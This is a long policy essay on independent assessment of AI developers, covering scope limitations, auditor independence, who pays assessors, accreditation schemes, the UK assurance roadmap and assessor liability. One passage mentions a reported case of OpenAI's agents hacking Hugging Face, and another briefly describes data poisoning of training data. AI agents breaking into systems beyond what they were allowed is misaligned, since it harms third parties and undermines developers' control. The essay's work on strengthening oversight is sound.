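Accountants call it a scope limitation when an auditor can't get evidence the work requires. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should draw adverse inferences if an AI company refuses access without adequate justification. As precedent, they cite two financial auditing standards, the IAASB's ISA 705 and the PCAOB's AS 3105.

Suppose a developer claims to have run its safety tests before each of its last ten releases, but won't hand over some of the logs. Under ISA 705, the auditor first asks management to lift the restriction. If management refuses, the auditor tells the people who oversee it, usually the board, and looks for the evidence elsewhere. Interviews with the engineers who ran the tests or records of computing use on the claimed test dates might help.

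If the other evidence isn't good enough, the auditor's next step depends on how much is missing. If the logs for one release are missing, the auditor might give a qualified conclusion that is clean except for that release. If the company withheld nearly all the logs, the auditor should withdraw if that is legal and practicable, and otherwise issue a disclaimer. Similarly, under AS 3105, an auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion when the client imposes restrictions that significantly limit the audit.

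Neither standard treats a refusal as proof that the claim is false, so a refusal alone doesn't justify an adverse opinion. If "adverse inference" means assuming the worst about whatever the company withheld, Brundage and colleagues go further than the standards they cite. An assessor can still reasonably become more sceptical of the company's other statements.

If both sides agree to a limit before the work starts, assessors can still report honestly as long as they disclose it. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July in the Hugging Face case, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Readers can't use a report on that week to judge what OpenAI did before or afterwards. Under the IAASB's standards, auditors should generally turn down a job if the proposed limits would prevent them from reaching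 a conclusion.

In its pilot with four companies in early 2026, METR let each company leave silently at any time before approving the use of its non-public information. All four stayed, but if one had left, the public could not have distinguished it from a company that METR had never approached. METR acknowledged that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

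## Independence and conflicts of interest

An assessor is independent if it can choose its methods, interpret the results and report them without undue influence from the company it assesses. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) extends the definition to influence from anyone who supplies the assessor's resources, such as computing power. Outsiders can rarely observe such influence, because an assessor who has softened a finding is unlikely to admit it and may not have noticed. They can more easily examine the arrangements that make such influence possible.

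### Who selects, pays, sets the scope and publishes

Suppose the maker of a résumé screener publishes a favourable report from an outside firm. An employer who is thinking of buying the screener could ask:

- Who selected the firm?
- Who paid it, and did the fee depend on the result?
- Who decided what the firm would examine?
- Who controlled what the firm could publish?
- What else does the firm sell to the maker, or hope to sell?

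Reading the contract would resolve most of these questions, but Brundage and colleagues report that the public rarely sees the terms on which frontier developers give assessors access.

Frontier companies largely control what outsiders assess, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). All four authors work for a foundation that promotes independent evaluation, so they have an interest in the matter. But the industry's own account is similar. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes its member firms as using outside assessments "where appropriate".

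A company can influence an assessment by means other than the auditor's fee. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe two audits of hiring software. HireVue commissioned an audit from the consulting firm ORCAA, controlled its scope, handled the publicity and required people to sign a nondisclosure agreement before reading the results. At pymetrics, the auditors used what they called a "cooperative audit", in which the vendor helped frame the questions. An outsider may need the vendor's help to ask sensible questions, but the vendor can also steer the questions away from weaknesses it knows about.

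The question of what else an evaluator sells to its client has become more pressing. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has partnered with Accenture to set up an evaluation practice. Accenture is mainly a consulting company, so anyone relying on the practice's reports would want to know what else Accenture sells to Anthropic and what it earns from helping other businesses use Anthropic's models.

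An assessor can also depend on a company that pays it nothing. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African projects that evaluated AI between 2022 and 2025. Some teams designed their own tests but did not control the computing, data, funding or model access they needed, and none of these teams achieved more than partial independence. This follows partly from how the researchers define independence, which includes being able to keep the work going. Still, they usefully distinguish a philanthropic grant, which they treat as under the evaluator's control for the funded period, from free credits, which the technology company providing them may be able to withdraw.

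### When an outside audit amounts to self-assessment

Kim and colleagues only require a third party to be outside the team behind the system, so a bank's internal auditors could qualify when they assess the work of its data scientists. Brundage and colleagues disagree, arguing that an internal audit department has some independence from product teams, but not enough to give credible assurance on its own. Internal auditors have less reason than the developers to defend a particular model, but they still work for a company that wants to sell it. As *Can AI be Auditable?* points out, internal audits also depend on the goodwill of the organisation that conducts them.

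Raji and colleagues argue that an outside audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from one the company does itself if the company selects and pays the auditor, determines the scope and access, and faces few consequences afterwards. The maker of the résumé screener, for example, could pick a firm known to be lenient, ask it to test for sex bias but not age bias, and give it only favourable data. If the firm still found a problem, the maker could keep the report private and do nothing about it.

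Raji and colleagues surveyed ten American third-party audit schemes, from toy safety to nursing homes. In six of them, including financial audits, the audited party selects and pays a private auditor. All six require auditors to be accredited, and two require them to rotate. Nearly all the schemes also have specific standards that limit how far a company can narrow the scope. In the other four, public inspectors do the work, and the regulator selects and pays them. Client payment is therefore common in established fields, but other rules partly make up for it, and most AI audits have fewer such rules.

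*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) ranks audits by who controls the auditor. The lowest level is self-review, followed by review by a second team in the same reporting line, and then by a separate organisation that the audited company pays. At the highest level, someone other than the audited company appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable rights of access. The paper places most third-party audits of algorithms one level below the highest. A charity that uses donors' money to examine a model at the developer's invitation doesn't fit clearly on this scale, because the developer doesn't pay it but can decide not to invite it again.

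### Five threats, and one that accountants did not foresee

The international ethics code for accountants sorts the pressures on an assessor into five threats.

A self-interest threat arises when the assessor stands to gain or lose from the result. For example, an engineer might leave an AI developer, keep her shares and then lead an outside assessment of its next model. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts on frontier AI hold shares in the companies they would be assessing. Access can matter as much as money. Assessors need developers' cooperation to see future models, so they may avoid findings or disclosures that could jeopardize that cooperation, even if no one at the developer asks them to.

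Self-review is the threat that an assessor will not properly judge work it did itself or advised on. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helps to design an AI developer's safety controls and then issues a favourable report on them. (Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments. She also points out that September's White House accord doesn't define independence.)

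Advocacy means promoting the client's position so strongly that the assessor stops being objective. For example, an assessment firm might tell legislators on a developer's behalf that the developer's safeguards make a new law unnecessary. If the firm later tested the safeguards and found them weak, it would have to contradict what it told legislators.

Familiarity, which grows out of a long or close relationship, is a risk for "embedded" evaluators, who would work inside AI companies as Dario Amodei proposed. According to Kalkar and colleagues, OpenAI has made a commitment similar to Anthropic's. An evaluator who works beside the safety team for a year will understand its methods much better than a visitor would, but may also come to like the team and accept its explanations too readily. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, in which auditing organisations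 were more lenient towards suppliers they had inspected before.

Intimidation is pressure that deters the assessor from acting objectively. A developer might threaten to end a contract unless the assessor drops a serious finding or narrows the scope to exclude it. Uninvited assessors also face legal threats. Raji and colleagues mention researchers at New York University who received a cease-and-desist demand while studying how Facebook delivers adverts.

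The accountants' list was written for human assessors, but AI can now do some of the checking. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* warns that an AI auditor built on the same model as the system it examines is likely to share its blind spots. This problem can arise even when the assessor has no financial ties to the developer. Suppose the system misses a fault with probability *p* and the AI auditor misses it with probability *q*. If their mistakes have a correlation of *ρ*, the chance that both miss the fault is *pq* + *ρ*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)). If each misses 10% of faults and the mistakes are unrelated, 1% of faults get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 5.5%, and with perfect correlation it is 10%, because the auditor catches none of the faults the system misses.

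### Helping a company and then judging it

Kim and colleagues want an outside assessor in order to reduce conflicts of interest, but they also want that assessor to recommend improvements and return to check on them. These aims conflict, because an assessor who returns is partly evaluating its own advice.

Suppose an assessor finds in March that a résumé screener selects older applicants at 70% of the rate for younger ones, and advises the developer to retrain the screener on more recent hiring decisions. When the assessor returns in September, it has a reason to hope that the advice worked. If the gap is still there, the assessor might accept an excuse that it would have challenged in March. It might also never ask whether retraining was the right remedy, because it has already decided that it was.

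How much a conflict of interest matters depends on what the assessor is grading. An assessor that chose the test data and set a tolerance in March has little room to flatter the screener in September, and another firm could repeat the calculation. It has much more room to be lenient when judging whether the developers consulted enough people. The danger is therefore greatest in process reviews, the main thing Kim and colleagues add to an audit.

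Their template bases its recommendations on its grading rubric, so another assessor would probably give similar advice. This is a little safer than inventing a remedy for one client, but an assessor who has spent a year telling a company how to reach a grade may still find it awkward to refuse that grade.

Selling advice to audit clients also gives auditors a financial motive to be lenient. According to Raji and colleagues, a 2014 study by Causholli and others found that financial auditors tended to do worse audits for clients who were willing to buy other services from them in future. Garages with more opportunities to sell other services were more likely to pass cars that failed emissions standards. Executive pay consultants recommended higher salaries for chief executives whose companies also bought other services from the consultants. However, one study found that the chance of selling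 other services did not affect the quality of independent expert reports for takeover targets. These are mostly observational studies from other fields, but most of them suggest that selling other services can bias an assessment.

A firm that both advises and assesses clients can give the two jobs to separate teams. No one then has to grade their own work, but the firm still loses money if its assessors fail what its advisers built. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of a credit rating agency whose internal surveillance team judged complex bundles of debt more accurately than its more business-oriented ratings team. This suggests that a separate team may judge better, but the public benefits only if the firm publishes that team's view.

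A stricter approach is to ban assessors from consulting for the companies they assess. Brundage and colleagues want firm boundaries between the two services, and New York City already disqualifies bias auditors who helped to develop or distribute the hiring tool. A ban is easier to check than a division between teams, because outsiders can look for payments. But it prevents companies from getting advice from people who have just studied their systems closely. It also reduces the number of eligible assessors in a field with few experts. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist organisations probably had only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI safety evaluation.

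A ban on all advice would go too far, since an assessor who explains why a system failed has usually suggested a remedy. The accountants' ethics code allows auditors to make recommendations but not to take over management's responsibilities. Under this rule, the résumé screener's assessor could report that the training data contained too few older people, but the developer would have to choose the new data and write the code, or hire someone else to do it. The line is not always clear, because a detailed enough recommendation is close to a design. For an important system, the company could also have a different firm do the September assessment. That would remove most of the self-review threat, but the new firm would have to learn the system from scratch.

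### Evidence on who pays

Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001, are the standard example of how fees can compromise auditors. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. Raji and colleagues report the common view that these payments and Andersen's fear of losing the client contributed to reckless accounting that overstated profits by $1.5 billion.

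The Enron scandal alone can't establish how much Arthur Andersen's fees influenced its audits, because a careless auditor might also have missed the problems. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the public companies they audited and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee auditors. Companies continued to pay for their own audits, however, and even without the consulting work, Andersen would have risked losing $25 million a year in audit fees from Enron.

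Stronger evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to hire an auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. To prevent cheating, existing rules barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. Yet an audit often cost less than measuring the pollution would have, which suggests that auditors did not take all the readings they reported.

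The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Plants in the control group kept hiring their own auditors. According to 3ie, an organisation that funds impact evaluations and supported the study, 233 plants were randomly chosen for a new system with four changes:

- The plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, set in advance and high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
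- An independent technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on how closely the readings matched the back-checks.

Near the end of the second year, the agencies also made back-checks at some of the control plants. They found that 29% of the auditors' reports there falsely showed a reading within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible. On average, the auditors' readings were 0.30 standard deviations lower than the back-checks. (A standard deviation is a measure of how much readings vary.)

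Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to report compliance falsely, a fall of about 80%. Their readings were 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher than the control group's, closing 50% to 70% of the gap. The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and the result held when the researchers compared each auditor's work under the two systems. The improvement therefore did not come only from the new system attracting more honest people. The existing limit of three years per plant had evidently not been enough to keep the audits honest.

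Raji and colleagues cite the experiment by Duflo and colleagues as evidence for paying auditors from a common pool. The experiment supports this, but it tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues also have non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped independently of the other changes. A government that introduced central payment without back-checks would be trying something the experiment did not test.

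Studies of other industries also suggest that payment by clients can affect assessments. Raji and colleagues report that car owners who can choose their own inspectors choose lenient ones. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the one paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

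Parts of the Gujarat system would be easier to copy for hiring tools than for frontier models. A second firm with the same data and the same version of the tool could repeat a bias test, much as the agency repeated the pollution readings, but it could not repeat a judgement about a company's safety culture in the same way. Random assignment also requires enough assessors who can do the same work. There may be enough firms that can calculate impact ratios, but a random draw for a frontier model could assign specialists in biological weapons to examine computing records. Developers would also object to sharing secrets with an assessor whose security they had no chance to vet.

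### Safeguards and their costs

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audits cover matters such as how a platform manages the risks from its recommendation algorithms. An auditor must not have provided other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to provide them for 12 months afterwards. It can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee can't depend on the result. The platform must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises and must not try to influence its work.

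Raji and colleagues criticised the original proposal for this law because it let platforms choose and pay their own auditors. The final version still allows this. It deals with self-review fairly well, but an auditor who wants to be rehired still has a reason to please the platform, and ten years is long enough to become familiar with a client. The ban on related services also reduces the choice of auditors, because a firm that has recently advised a platform on compliance must wait before auditing it.

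AEF-1 is a 2025 standard for AI evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, whose founding members include METR and Transluce. According to Adan and colleagues, it sets minimum conditions for an evaluation to count as independent. Evaluators need enough computing power and time, at least open-ended access to query the model, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of results. Brundage and colleagues add that payment can't depend on the findings and that evaluators must disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence.

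AEF-1 covers scope and interpretation more fully than Article 37 does. But disclosing a conflict doesn't remove it. Adan and colleagues also point out that the standard assesses a specific evaluation and assumes the evaluator already has enough access. An evaluation could meet every condition even if the evaluator was worried about getting access to the next model.

Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for staff who move between developers and assessors in either direction. These make it harder for a developer to reward a friendly assessor with a job, or for a former employee to assess former colleagues' work. But they could also exclude the people who best understand a frontier model, who may have only just left the company that built it. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task, but admit that the subcontractor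 could then be running the assessment while someone else is officially in charge.

They would also bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, and have other team members disclose theirs. Former employees can find it hard to sell such shares quickly if the company is private. A public register of conflicts would let readers look up these interests. It is cheap, but someone has to keep it accurate, and it may not settle whether an interest is large enough to matter. For example, an assessor might own part of an AI company indirectly through a pension invested in an index fund.

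A cap on revenue from any one client would make it easier for an assessor to drop a client. In other fields, the benchmark is typically 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. There may not be enough frontier developers for such a cap to work, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. An assessor with six clients that paid equally would get about 17% of its revenue from each and exceed both limits. It could take on other kinds of work, or regulators could set a higher limit, which would offer less protection.

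*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends rotating embedded evaluators to reduce their familiarity with the developer. It also warns that a developer with too much control over the evaluators' access, notes or records could undermine their independence. The evidence on rotation is mixed. Raji and colleagues cite a study that found few benefits from changing the partner in charge of a financial audit, although companies corrected their past accounts more often in the first two years after a change. This may be because new partners notice things their predecessors had stopped seeing. But newcomers also have to learn the business, and a frontier developer's systems could take months to understand.

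Assessors can adopt some safeguards without waiting for a law. UMass Chan Medical School's *Independence and Safeguards* describes an assessment service that fixes its clinical scenarios and scoring criteria before looking at a system's outputs. Setting the criteria in advance prevents an assessor from adjusting them to suit a client, though it can't help if they were too easy from the start. Applicants can correct factual errors but don't control the ratings.

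None of these measures stops the assessed company from paying the assessor. Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives but do not recommend one, because there is little evidence on how well they work. The table sets out the likely advantage and weakness of each.

| Who pays | Advantage | Problem left unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | An insurer loses money if the assessor misses a risk it has covered | It has little reason to pay for finding harms outside its policies, and some insurers exclude AI altogether |
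| A pool run by a regulator | The company can't use the fee to reward or punish the assessor | The assessor may want to please the regulator, and someone has to fund the pool |
| Businesses that use the model | They need to know whether the model is reliable | They may care less about harm to other people, and each would prefer another customer to pay |
| An industry-wide levy | No single company controls the money | Companies may have collective influence if their own industry body distributes it |

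Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund and suggests that the Frontier Model Forum start it with money from its founding members. This would be quick to set up because the companies already belong to the forum, but an assessor would still take money from a body made up of the companies it assesses. An independent board could choose the assessors instead. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* proposes that no single funder be essential to an evaluation organisation and that AI companies have no seats on its board.

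Brundage and colleagues wanted to see progress on new payment models by the end of 2026. In November, Kalkar and colleagues were still asking how assessors could be financially independent of companies without burdening taxpayers.

Changing who pays for an assessment would still leave the developer in control of access. Even if a donor or insurer funds the work, the assessor cannot examine an unreleased model unless the developer agrees. To remove that dependence, assessors would need a right of access that the developer could not withdraw after an unwelcome finding.

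## Competence and who checks the assessor

An assessor with a guaranteed right of access can still reach the wrong conclusion if it lacks skill. Suppose one in five résumé screeners discriminates against older applicants, and an independent firm with no grasp of statistics fails one screener in ten, roughly at random. A screener that passes is still 20% likely to discriminate, the same as before the assessment. The firm's independence may even do harm, because readers who check only for conflicts of interest will trust its report.

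### The skills an assessment needs

The practitioners interviewed for *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) broadly agreed that assessors need technical knowledge, a grasp of law and policy, and experience of managing risk. The specific skills depend on the system. An assessor of a résumé screener has to know how to draw a sample, what to do about applicants whose sex or race is missing, and when a gap between groups is too small to be meaningful. Assessing generative models takes other skills as well, since their answers can change when someone rewords a question slightly. One practitioner said the methods for evaluating AI agents, which act with little supervision, were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models.

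Security work has a similar division. A conventional security firm can test whether a contractor's password opens the server that holds a model's weights. It may not think to check for data poisoning, in which an attacker plants false examples in the training data to change how the model behaves. Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to see the security firm's findings and look for such gaps, even if the company hired that firm separately.

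Assessors also need to know the field in which people use the system. "You cannot code for a world you don't understand," one auditor told Groves and colleagues. Someone who has studied how discrimination works in housing markets, for instance, can choose better fairness tests for a system that allocates homes.

Competence also includes knowing how to handle evidence. Given a developer's spreadsheet of test results, a trained auditor would ask who made it, trace some of the figures back to the logs, and keep notes that let someone else repeat the check. A machine-learning engineer without that training might accept the spreadsheet because the numbers look plausible.

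Nobody is likely to have all these skills, and the interviewees preferred a team of specialists to generalists. The specialists must still understand one another. A lawyer, for example, has to explain what counts as discrimination precisely enough for an engineer to measure it. Small firms may not be able to afford such a team, so Brundage and colleagues would let assessors subcontract, with one lead auditor responsible for the whole assessment.

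There is no clear route into AI auditing. The Alan Turing Institute studied AI auditors' skills for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) summarises the results. The study found that firms mostly trained their own auditors because outside courses were expensive or had little practical use.

### How established fields check their assessors

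ISO/IEC 17021-1 is the international standard for organisations that certify management systems of any kind, from food safety to information security. It requires a certifier to define what its auditors need to know for each kind of client and to show that they know it. The certifier can't sell a client advice on the system it certifies, and the people who carried out an audit can't decide whether to certify the client.

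An accreditation body checks that the certifier follows these rules. In Britain this is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), whose staff read the certifier's files and watch its auditors at work. The government appoints UKAS, and accreditation bodies from other countries examine it. So if the maker of a résumé screener has an accredited certificate, the certifier has checked the company, UKAS has checked the certifier, and foreign accreditation bodies have checked UKAS.

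ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, extends this chain to certifiers of AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. It adds requirements for audit teams' knowledge of AI and its risks, and for how much time an audit should take. Without rules like these, a certifier could send an auditor whose experience was all in information security. In September 2025, DSIT reported that UKAS was piloting accreditation for certifying AI management systems.

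Both standards cover audits of management systems. The nearest equivalent for measuring a model's error rate is ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories.

The EU has a similar chain, backed by law. A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that a member state has authorised to check certain products before they go on sale in the EU. The AI Act extends this arrangement to some high-risk AI systems. An authority in each country examines applicants, or has the national accreditation body do so, and then notifies the European Commission and the other member states, which can object.

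Notified bodies under the Act need competent staff and must be independent of the companies they assess and of those companies' competitors. They may subcontract work, but they remain fully responsible for it and must know enough to judge it. The national authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw the authorisation of a body that does not meet these requirements.

An authorised assessor can still check badly. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV's auditors announced their visits and checked procedures and documents rather than implants, so the company could hide the silicone. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test products, though they had to act on signs that something was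 wrong. An AI developer could mislead a notified body in much the same way if the body read only the developer's test reports.

In the United States, checks on accountants start with individual licensing by state boards. According to the Journal of Accountancy, a licensed accountant must have relevant expertise on the team, which for AI includes an understanding of code and data security. Firms that do assurance work also generally go through peer review every three years, when accountants from outside the firm re-examine a sample of its engagements. This review should catch an AI assessment with missing evidence, but a reviewer who knew little about AI could fail to notice that the bias test made no sense.

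None of these arrangements was designed for evaluators of frontier models. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still calling for an accreditation programme for them, with a basic tier and endorsements for specialisms such as cybersecurity or biosecurity. Under their proposal, people without accreditation could do limited technical work, which would let academics help while they learned.

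### The UK's roadmap

DSIT counted more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market in 2024 and put its value at about £1 billion. It found four problems:

- Buyers couldn't tell how good the services were. Professional certificates existed, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of them. A World Privacy Forum report had suggested that up to 38% of AI governance tools might use metrics that could lead to harm.
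- Firms struggled to find staff with the right mix of skills.
- Assessors often couldn't get the information they needed from clients.
- Developers and assessors had few places to work together on new methods, and investors had little reason to pay for them.

DSIT considered three ways to raise quality, and left the certification of AI products out of scope. It favoured certifying or registering individual professionals. A certificate would usually follow training, while a register would record people whose existing skills met a professional standard. Either would help clients and employers recognise competent people. But DSIT thought it was too early to set up a regulated body, and planned to begin with a code of ethics and a description of the skills required. It suggested certifying auditing first because that specialism was relatively mature.

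DSIT also considered certifying the processes that assessors use, such as a particular firm's bias test. This could make services more consistent, but DSIT expected it to be slow and expensive. In cybersecurity, Common Criteria certification took six months to a year on average, and many firms decided against it because of the cost. Assessors also combine methods differently for each client, and a certificate might imply that experts agreed on a method when they didn't.

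DSIT also considered accrediting the assessment firms, but their services varied so much that general requirements would be hard to write, and there were few standards to accredit them against. It thought a more practical step for now would be for an accredited body to certify the firms' management systems.

This reasoning is a little uneven. If experts don't agree on how to test a model, it is hard to certify either the test or a person's ability to do it. But professionals can keep learning, whereas a certified process stays fixed until someone certifies a new version. A code of ethics also needs less technical agreement than a testing standard.

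### What has happened since

In January 2026, the government announced a Centre for AI Measurement, run by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), to develop and validate ways of testing AI. The contract, which runs until March 2030, is worth £10.5 million before tax, according to the government's procurement site, Find a Tender (2026). The centre is meant to deliver the aims of an £11 million innovation fund that the roadmap had promised to open in spring 2026. In September, techUK's *One year on* (2026) still described the fund as opening for applications.

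A consortium to build the profession followed in June, led by BCS, the chartered institute for IT. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists the members, which include UKAS, NPL, the standards body BSI and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society. In its first year, the consortium is due to produce a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics with a process for registration, and requirements on access to information. BCS had already called for a register of AI assurance professionals and said its recommendations featured throughout the roadmap, so it may gain members and influence if a register follows.

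In July 2026 the government announced that it would abolish DSIT, the department behind the roadmap, and split its work among three departments, according to UK Parliament's *Machinery of government changes* (2026). In September, ministers admitted that parts of DSIT still had no destination, as Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*.

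The tech industry body techUK said that month that the sector had no agreed competency framework and no professional body to uphold standards. By 30 November, *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (Buckley, 2026) described delivery of the roadmap as well underway. Both seem fair, since the work has started but an employer still can't use it to choose an assessor.

### What practitioners think of certification

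*Going pro?* is the main study of whether certifying individual assessors would help. For the study, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, carried out 15 semi-structured interviews between November 2024 and February 2025. The interviewees were auditors, model evaluators, and people from standards bodies and firms that sell training. Those named include Ryan Carrier of ForHumanity, Shea Brown of BABL AI and Chris Painter of METR. Because the sample is small and many of the interviewees work in the industry, the study is better evidence of the range of opinion in the field than of how common each view is. It also can't show whether certified assessors do better work.

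Nearly all the interviewees wanted some form of certification or accreditation, but they disagreed about who should provide it, and many suggested their own organisation. They generally agreed that governments or national accreditation schemes should back it. Groves and colleagues warn that without a trusted body of that kind, companies with other motives could take over the field.

The interviewees also expected problems with certification. Clients may not be able to tell a demanding certificate from one that only looks impressive. Experienced people may not bother to get one, so a certificate could become a sign of inexperience. More dangerously, someone with a general certificate may feel qualified to approve a medical or financial system they don't understand. Groves and colleagues therefore recommend separate tracks for different specialisms. Two interviewees wanted regulators to be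 able to act against certified people who break professional rules.

Better assessors won't help much if the standards they apply are loose. One auditor complained that a company could meet some criteria in ISO/IEC 42001 "by doing the littlest amount or by doing an enormous amount". A skilled auditor would notice the difference but might have to issue the same certificate.

### An auditor of auditors

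Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body to oversee auditors of frontier AI companies, modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies. The new body would write standards, subject to government approval, and accredit auditors. It would also inspect their work, sometimes by having a second auditor with the same access repeat an audit. It could fine auditors or take away their accreditation. As a non-profit, it could pay more than a government agency, which matters when AI companies compete for the same people.

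The PCAOB's record gives some support to both sides. Its staff reported that in 46% of the audits they inspected in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors pick many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Without inspections, few outsiders would have known about these failings, but it is discouraging that they were so common two decades after Congress created the board.

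An AI version would also need inspectors who understood frontier models, and these would have to come from the same small pool as the auditors and the developers' own safety teams. It would probably need new laws. The industry or a single government might come to dominate it. To guard against this, Brundage and colleagues want several sources of funding, many board members from outside both AI and auditing, and a role for more than one government in appointing them. Until such a body exists, they want companies, insurers and philanthropists to pay for public reports on audit quality, including whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

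Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess frontier models. The proposed body would police these organisations, but it would also make their services more credible and perhaps easier to sell.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, suggest that Britain use existing institutions to check assessors. The government's AI Security Institute would help to set requirements for assessors, particularly those working on critical infrastructure, and UKAS would certify the firms that met them. This would be quicker than creating a new body, though they accept that the institute would need a wider mandate. The institute also relies on developers' goodwill to see unreleased models. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them, and restoring access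 took 17 days. An overseer that depends on developers for access might hesitate to criticise an assessor that a large developer liked.

### Making assessors liable

If assessors had to pay for harm caused by false assurance, they would have a financial reason to be careful, which might offset the temptation to please a paying client. People who had relied on the report could also claim compensation from the assessor.

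Brundage and colleagues worry that an assessor's liability could be out of proportion to its resources and fees. Assessors usually have far less money than developers, and their fees are small compared with the possible harm. Suppose an assessor charges $500,000 to examine a frontier model and would be liable for $1 billion if it missed a serious fault. Even a 0.1% chance of that would cost it $1 million on average, twice its fee. It would do better to refuse the job, and the riskiest models might then get no outside assessment. An assessor that took the job might protect itself by writing a report too vague to be wrong. The developer could also sue the assessor if an honest but critical finding drove down the developer's share price.

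Liability for negligence alone would be less severe, since a careful assessor would not have to pay for a fault that nobody could have been expected to find. Brundage and colleagues suggest a limited "safe harbour" that would legally protect auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practice. They warn against a version that leaves neither the developer nor the auditor liable. But courts can't easily apply such a rule until there is an established best practice to compare the auditor's work with.

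Who can sue the assessor also matters. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the UK's House of Lords held that a company's auditor owed no duty to investors who relied on the accounts when buying shares. A rejected job applicant who never saw the résumé screener's audit might find it even harder to bring a claim. Courts have disagreed about TÜV's liability for the breast implants. Germany's highest civil court rejected one woman's claim in 2017, while a Paris appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent.

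The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability, which at least makes it more likely that a successful claimant gets paid. A cheaper measure is to require the lead auditor to sign the report. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that this requirement improved financial audits.

### Accountants, certifiers and technical evaluators

Accountancy firms argue that they already have the licences, ethical rules and standards of evidence that AI assessment needs. The Journal of Accountancy makes this case in an article by a staff writer at the AICPA, which quotes an executive at EY, a firm that is expanding its AI assurance services. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* notes that the UK roadmap's focus on independence, competence and ethics matches the institute's own code. The claim is fair, but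 Brown's account of the EU's platform audits, in which large accounting firms struggled to assess how algorithms behaved, suggests that these strengths don't make up for a lack of technical skill or criteria.

Certification bodies can cite their accreditation, regular return visits and power to withdraw a certificate. BSI also sells a service that tests algorithms and datasets, so the limits of management-system audits don't apply to everything certifiers do. But certifiers earn money from each certificate, so they gain if governments and customers come to treat certificates as the normal proof of good practice. BSI is also helping to write the UK's skills framework, which could affect its own business.

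Technical evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research are the most likely to find a hidden ability in a frontier model, and an accountant would be very unlikely to find one unaided. They are also the least supervised of the three groups. Even non-profit evaluators have an interest in what the rules require, because they need money and access to models, and rules that favoured technical testing would bring them more of both.

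No single type of assessor can do the whole job for a frontier company. Brundage and colleagues suggest that large professional firms team up with specialist evaluators, which seems sensible but leaves open who should lead. An accountant or certifier could lead on a claim that a company followed its release procedure, and ask an engineer about the logs. The evaluator should lead on a claim that a model can't help make a biological weapon, because whoever takes responsibility for that conclusion must be able to judge the tests.

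### Whether accreditation is premature

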